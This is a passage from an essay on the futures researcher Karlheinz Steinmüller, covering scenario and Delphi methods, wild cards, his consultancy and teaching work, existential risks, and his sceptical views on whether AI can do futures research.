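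Real projects need a computer for this step. With ten factors and three developments for each, there are 59,049 combinations, and the team has to judge 405 pairs of developments for consistency. The team then chooses a few combinations that are consistent and clearly different, and someone writes each one up as a story leading from the present to the target year. The team may then test the scenarios against a wild card, an improbable event with very large effects. Finally, it asks what the client should do in each scenario and whether any measure would be useful in all of them.

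This procedure starts from the present and works forward. A team can also start with a future it wants and work backwards to the decisions that would lead there. Such normative scenarios are useful for planning, but they provide little information about how likely the desired future is.

The method's main weakness is that it depends so much on the team's judgement, which can easily be wrong. The calculation looks exact, but the computer can only combine the team's opinions. In the mining town example, if residents can commute out, workers can also commute in, so the town could attract new industries and still shrink. The team ruled out that combination too early, and readers of the finished scenarios will not notice that it is missing.

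Good writing creates another problem, since readers often judge a scenario more probable when it has more vivid detail. Each added detail makes it less probable, because one more thing has to come true. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports an experiment with professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second scenario cannot be more likely, because it includes the break in relations and adds an invasion, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high. A novelist who writes scenarios should worry about this more than most, because he is skilled at making an invented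 world convincing.

### Running a Delphi survey

Delphi also comes from RAND, where researchers named it after the Greek oracle. Aichholzer's *Das ExpertInnen-Delphi* (2002) describes it as a fairly strongly structured process of group communication among experts. The structure is meant to avoid the problems of an ordinary meeting, where a professor with a loud voice can decide the outcome and people dislike backing down in public.

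The organisers send precise statements about possible developments to a panel of experts, who answer separately and anonymously. A typical question asks in which year something will happen. The organisers then work out the median, or middle answer, and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. They send these figures and the experts' reasons back to the panel, usually asking those with extreme answers to explain them. The experts then answer again, and the process repeats until the answers no longer change much.

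The following example uses invented figures to show one round of feedback with seven experts on when half of all households will own a videophone.

| | First answer | Answer after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2003 | 2005 |
| Expert B | 2005 | 2007 |
| Expert C | 2006 | 2008 |
| Expert D | 2010 | 2012 |
| Expert E | 2012 | 2012 |
| Expert F | 2020 | 2018 |
| Expert G | 2035 | 2035 |
| **Lower quartile** | 2005 | 2007 |
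| **Median** | 2010 | 2012 |
| **Upper quartile** | 2020 | 2018 |

After the first round, the organisers report a median of 2010, with the middle half of the answers between 2005 and 2020. Expert G explains that the technology will be cheap long before 2035, but that most people do not want to be seen when they answer the telephone. Several colleagues had thought only about the price, so they push their estimates back by two years. The gap between the quartiles shrinks from 15 years to 11.

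The organisers use the median because one extreme answer cannot shift it. If G had first answered 2100, the average would have risen from 2013 to 2022, while the median would have stayed at 2010.

The most important objection to the method is that experts can agree and still be wrong. In an early RAND experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was at first a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice as high. Nobody found out whether the estimates had become more accurate, because no such attack took place. Experts may change their answers because of a good argument or because they are uneasy about standing alone, and the quartiles look the same in both cases.

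Much also depends on the design. Häder (1998), in *Neuere Entwicklungen bei der Delphi-Methode*, deals separately with the number of rounds, anonymity, the choice of experts, the size of the panel and "panel mortality", the term for experts who stop replying. In the videophone example, if G drops out before the second round, the gap between the quartiles falls from 11 years to 5. The organisers could easily mistake this for consensus, although nobody else has changed their answer.

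Specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject, and a survey can only cover the developments its organisers thought to ask about. In 1993 the German research ministry published a national Delphi survey with more than a thousand statements about science and technology, most of them taken from a Japanese survey. This made it possible to compare the two countries' experts, but Germans were largely answering questions that the Japanese had considered important.

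### Is it a science?

In the 1997 report, Steinmüller defends futures research against the charge that it is not a science. Critics argue that nobody can observe what the field studies, because the future does not exist yet. They also argue that its results are hard to test, since a set of four scenarios will usually contain one that looks roughly right afterwards. Finally, they object that futures researchers openly consider what is desirable, while scientists are supposed to describe what is.

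The weakest objection is that futures research has no object to study. Cosmologists and historians cannot observe their objects directly either, and work from traces that exist now. Futures researchers likewise study present trends, plans and expectations. The comparison is imperfect because the future, unlike the past, has left no traces, but it shows that research does not require direct observation.

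The third objection rests on a fact that futures researchers readily admit. According to IZT, futures research always contains normative elements as well as analytical and descriptive ones. Medicine does too, since doctors prefer health to illness, and few people conclude that medical research is unscientific. Researchers should say openly which values they have assumed, so that a reader with other values can see what would change. This is compatible with Steinmüller's wish to keep emotion out of the field, because a researcher can state a value without getting emotional about it.

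The main difficulty is testing the methods. Anybody can check straight away what a conditional statement assumes and whether its conclusions follow, which is a good reason for scenario teams to document every step, including the combinations they rejected. But this only tests the reasoning. To find out whether the methods work better than a well-informed guess, somebody has to compare a large number of studies with what happened over the next twenty or thirty years, and clients seldom pay for that.

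## Z_punkt, university teaching and views on artificial intelligence, 1997 to 2026

Steinmüller has spent most of his career doing futures research for clients, most of whom want help with a decision they have to make soon. In 1997, while still employed at the SFZ, he became a founding partner of Z_punkt with Burmeister. The company first called itself a "Büro für Zukunftsgestaltung" (office for shaping the future) and now uses the English name "The Foresight Company". He left the SFZ in 2001 to become Z_punkt's scientific director.

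Z_punkt does foresight, meaning futures studies that inform decisions by companies and public bodies. In his *Short CV*, Steinmüller describes his clients as large, mostly German enterprises and public administrations, including ministries and the European Commission. His German CV names only publicly funded projects, so outsiders can see little of the work for companies. In 2019 he worked on scenarios for Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, and on wild cards for the German armed forces. In 2021 and 2022 he worked for the European Environment Agency on scenarios for a sustainable Europe. The most recent entry is a workshop on the future of health at Ruhr University Bochum, dated 2024 to 2026.

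As scientific director of Z_punkt, Steinmüller is responsible for the quality of the company's methods and the scientific basis of its work, according to its profile of him, *Dr. Karlheinz Steinmüller*. The CV that gives him this title also lists an article from 2026, so he still held the post in his mid-seventies.

Since 2010 he has also taught on the master's course in futures studies at Freie Universität Berlin, covering the history and foundations of the field. He has a "Lehrauftrag" (a contract to teach particular classes), not a professorship. In 2015 he co-edited a handbook of standards and quality criteria for futures research, which appeared in English in 2022.

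### Wild cards

Steinmüller has worked for more than twenty years on wild cards, the improbable events that can upset a scenario. He and Angela Steinmüller published a book about them in 2003 and expanded it a year later as *Wild Cards: Wenn das Unwahrscheinliche eintritt* ("Wild Cards: When the Improbable Happens"; Steinmüller and Steinmüller, 2004). Several chapters on method come before a catalogue of cases. His CV gives the number of cases as 57, the book's web page gives 55, and the published table of contents lists 58 titles, from "Euro collapse" to "Brussels speaks Latin".

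The book's introduction, *Prognosen von gestern, Überraschungen von heute* (Steinmüller, 2004), begins with 1960s forecasts of nuclear-powered cars and weekend trips to the Moon. Forecasters usually extend existing trends, but a single event can break a trend that has held for decades.

Three institutes in France, Denmark and the United States introduced the concept of wild cards in 1992 with business in mind, and defined a wild card by its low probability and high impact. Steinmüller thinks this definition, which comes from risk analysis, misses the essential point that a wild card changes how people think. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had little effect on public attitudes, but Chernobyl, seven years later, finally turned West German opinion against nuclear power. He calls such events "Zukunftsbeben", or future quakes. Afterwards, people also reinterpret the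 past and find a clear line of warning signs that nobody had taken seriously.

He also doubts that anyone can calculate the probability of a wild card. Seismologists can estimate the risk of an earthquake because they have long records and the geology stays the same, but a wild card changes the underlying conditions. His example is the privatisation of Germany's motorways, and whether its chance over the next twenty years is one in ten or one in a hundred. The twenty years are now over and the motorways still belong to the state, but this is only weak evidence for either estimate, because the first made this outcome 90 per cent likely and the second 99 per cent.

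Researchers find wild cards by asking "what if?" in workshops and by looking for weak signals, small changes in the present that may point to a large one later. Fiction is another source. In *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight* (Hauptman and Steinmüller, 2018), he and his colleague Aharon Hauptman describe iKNOW, a European Union project whose researchers screened many science fiction books and invited authors to workshops. The ideas they gathered this way were about as good as those from other sources.

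Interpretation is the difficult part. Nancy Kress's novel *Beggars in Spain* and its sequels are about people who never sleep. Hauptman and Steinmüller offer three readings: a satire on the trend towards shorter nights, an anticipation of human evolution, and a criticism of mental overload. A researcher would look for different evidence for each. The 2004 catalogue has an entry called "Sleeping is out".

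The next step is to describe the event and trace its consequences. In one of Steinmüller's cases, engineers achieve a breakthrough in fuel cells, which turn hydrogen into electricity, and make them light and cheap. Hydrogen cars become practical, and buildings can store energy in fuel cells. Some companies seize the opportunity and drive others out of the market. Because people can store solar power cheaply, it becomes much more useful, and energy supply becomes more decentralised. Oil may then lose importance, and a technical advance in one or two industries becomes an event in world politics. As the chain of consequences gets longer, feedback matters more and the final outcome becomes less certain.

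A planner can then test a plan against the case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an oil company wants to build a refinery for 1,000 million euros, which should earn 100 million a year for twenty years. After five years, the fuel-cell breakthrough cuts the earnings by 80 per cent. The refinery earns 500 million before the breakthrough and 300 million after it, so the company loses 200 million. It could instead build half the refinery now and the other half after five years, if there has been no breakthrough by then. Ignoring interest, the results over the twenty years are as follows.

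| Profit or loss in millions of euros | No breakthrough | Breakthrough after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Build the whole refinery now | +1,000 | −200 |
| Build half now, half later | +750 | −100 |

The great advantage of the test is that it reveals the plan's weakness without anyone having to estimate a probability. But the company must still decide whether to take the precaution. Building in two stages saves 100 million if the breakthrough comes and costs 250 million if it doesn't, so on average it pays only if the chance of a breakthrough is above 71 per cent, and an event that likely is no longer a wild card. The company would do better to look for a cheaper precaution, such as watching the price of fuel cells and delaying the contract if it starts to fall.

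Even that might have failed. Fuel cells remained expensive, and cheap lithium batteries brought electric cars and home storage of solar power instead. The case was wrong about the technology but fairly accurate about the consequences, which suggests that planners should watch for the effect they fear as well as the cause they imagined.

Two other titles in the catalogue, "world financial crash" and "The new plague", look prophetic after the banking crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. But as with science fiction, a long list will produce a few hits by chance, and many epidemiologists had expected a pandemic sooner or later. The catalogue was not meant to predict anything, so it shouldn't be judged on its hits or misses.

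A wild card is by definition a surprise, so it is unclear how anyone could list one in advance. Hauptman and Steinmüller concede that nobody can analyse a truly unknown event. They treat invented wild cards as "proxies" for it, which give planners practice in thinking about a future unlike the present. The exercise also works against denial, which they consider a common cause of surprise in organisations. This defence is sensible, but it turns the method into a kind of training. Testing whether it works would mean comparing organisations that had practised with others that had not, after a shock that neither had on its list.

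In *Wild Cards in Podcasts*, a page on his website, Steinmüller points out that even the Finnish government's Report on the Future took up wild cards in autumn 2025. His CV lists an article of his own on the subject under the same report, so this is only partly an outside endorsement. The page also mentions an April 2026 podcast from Wismar University of Applied Sciences, in which he argued that companies and public authorities need extreme scenarios to build effective strategies, and that such scenarios are now part of their core business. A consultancy that supplies these scenarios has a commercial interest in that argument, although the pandemic and the war in Ukraine have made it easier to accept.

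### Technologies and their misuse

Steinmüller's *Die Zukunft der Technologien* ("The Future of Technologies", 2006) is about technology foresight, the study of which technologies may become available, as distinct from technology assessment, the study of how they would affect society. The book introduces the "art" of foresight, describes developments in sixteen fields of technology, and ends with "utopian technologies" and the very long term. He has also written a short paper in favour of technology scenarios, which is in the *Download Area* of his website.

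Old forecasts show why a scenario may be more useful than a predicted date. In a talk in Bolzano, *Was bedeutet es, in die Zukunft zu schauen?* (Steinmüller, 2011), he presented a mobile telephone that an author had imagined in 1910 and an "Aeromobil" from 1920. Billions of people now carry mobile telephones, but the Aeromobil never became an everyday means of transport. Cost, safety and habit mattered as much as engineering, and a scenario can include these factors.

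A scenario also connects foresight with assessment, because it has to include people using the technology. Hauptman and Steinmüller quote the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's view that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not the automobile. They describe science fiction as close to a fictional kind of technology assessment. They argue that novelists sometimes have a more accurate picture of people and technology than futures researchers, because novelists consider everyday behaviour and how people could abuse an invention. They add that most science fiction falls short of this ideal.

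FESTOS, a European Union project, studied how emerging technologies could be abused to threaten security. Four narrative scenarios from the project appeared in *Envisioning Uncertain Futures*, which Steinmüller edited with Roman Peperhove and Hans-Liudger Dienel. An ordinary assessment of a new drone might cover noise, accidents and jobs, while a security scenario starts with somebody who wants to do harm and describes what the drone would let them do. Narrative suits this purpose because a story can show a criminal's motives and plans better than a table of risks can. The drawback is that a detailed story about misuse can give someone the idea.

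### Threats to humanity

Some of the wild cards in the catalogue, such as an asteroid impact, could endanger everyone on Earth. In June 2016 Steinmüller discussed such dangers in a public lecture at Freie Universität Berlin, *Ein wirklich weiter Blick in die Zukunft* ("A Really Long Look into the Future"). He asked, among other things, what the "silence of the universe" implies about humanity's prospects. If technical civilisations usually survived and spread, astronomers might expect to see signs of older ones, but they have found none. Such civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, or they may hardly ever arise; the silence is consistent with both.

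He took a more systematic approach in a paper with the risk researcher Lars Gerhold, published in the *Zeitschrift für Zukunftsforschung* in March 2021. According to *Existential Threats*, a notice on his website, they analysed twenty dangers to all humankind, including nuclear war, asteroids, and alien or artificial intelligence. Eight experts assessed how uncertain each threat was and how people could prevent the final catastrophe. Eight experts are few for twenty such different subjects, since a specialist in asteroids has no special knowledge of AI. But there is no larger body of experience to draw on, because none of these catastrophes has ever happened.

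### The electronic Pythia

In the same month, Steinmüller gave a talk on what AI could do for futures research. The audience came from the Netzwerk Zukunftsforschung, an association of futures researchers, and from the Berlin master's course and its alumni. He turned the talk into an essay, *Kann Künstliche Intelligenz Zukunftsforschung?* ("Can Artificial Intelligence Do Futures Research?"; Steinmüller, 2022), subtitled "a speculative stimulus". The *Zeitschrift für Zukunftsforschung* printed it in a discussion forum with readers' replies, and its editors were pleased by how many people had taken part.

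He summarised his position in English in *The Electronic Pythia*, an undated note written after the essay appeared. Pythia was the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. He writes that AI has revived the old dream of a supercomputer that issues precise and objective predictions, and that East German economists of the 1960s had hoped for something similar from cybernetics. At the time, futures researchers used AI only for data analysis and some kinds of horizon scanning, the systematic search of news and research for early signs of change.

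He distinguishes three longer-term scenarios. In the first, progress is gradual and researchers use AI for particular tasks. In the second, they work in teams with AI systems as powerful assistants. The third is the electronic Pythia, an oracle whose predictions and recommendations rest on information and procedures that no human can follow.

The oracle would be a problem for futures research even if it were usually right. Clients can examine the assumptions behind a scenario and reject any that look wrong, but they could judge the oracle only by its record, which would take decades to build for long-range forecasts.

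Steinmüller doubts that such an oracle is possible. It would require general AI, a system that can deal with any kind of problem as people do. He considers general AI hyped because, he argues, common sense comes from having a body and living in a particular situation. People have slipped and been tired, so they know that a wet floor is slippery and that a tired guest wants to go home. In his view, a machine without a body or a situation lacks this knowledge, and it is "at best open" whether AI can overcome this limitation.

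This argument has become much weaker. Language models have no bodies, but they have learned a great deal of common sense from text written by people who do. By late 2026, AI agents could also carry out substantial research tasks with little supervision. His second scenario now seems to describe the present, and calling general AI hyped is hard to defend. A body may still matter for some kinds of judgement, but he would need to say which ones. Long-range forecasting is a separate problem, because the future would still be open even for a machine with perfect common sense.

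His inclusion of AI among the threats to humanity is consistent with his scepticism. A wild card can be improbable and still deserve attention, and a powerful system without common sense could be more dangerous than one with it.

It is harder to say whether his view has changed. The title of his 2018 article, "Artificial Intelligence: Promises and Myths", fits the later scepticism. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, he contributed "Meine Erfahrungen mit künstlicher Intelligenz" ("My Experiences with Artificial Intelligence") to *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024* (Wylutzki and Kettlitz, 2024), a yearbook with a special section on AI. This title suggests a more personal approach, perhaps because he had tried the new programs himself, but titles are weak evidence that he changed his mind.

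The strongest point in *The Electronic Pythia* holds however good AI becomes. Steinmüller expects clients and other audiences to demand heavy use of AI, and then what they believe it can do will matter more than what it can actually do. A consultancy may find that forecasts made with AI sell better, whether or not AI makes them more accurate. Clients who distrust AI could make the opposite mistake and reject a sound analysis because a machine helped produce it. Either way, clients would be judging a forecast by its origin, which is tempting when nobody can check it for twenty years.
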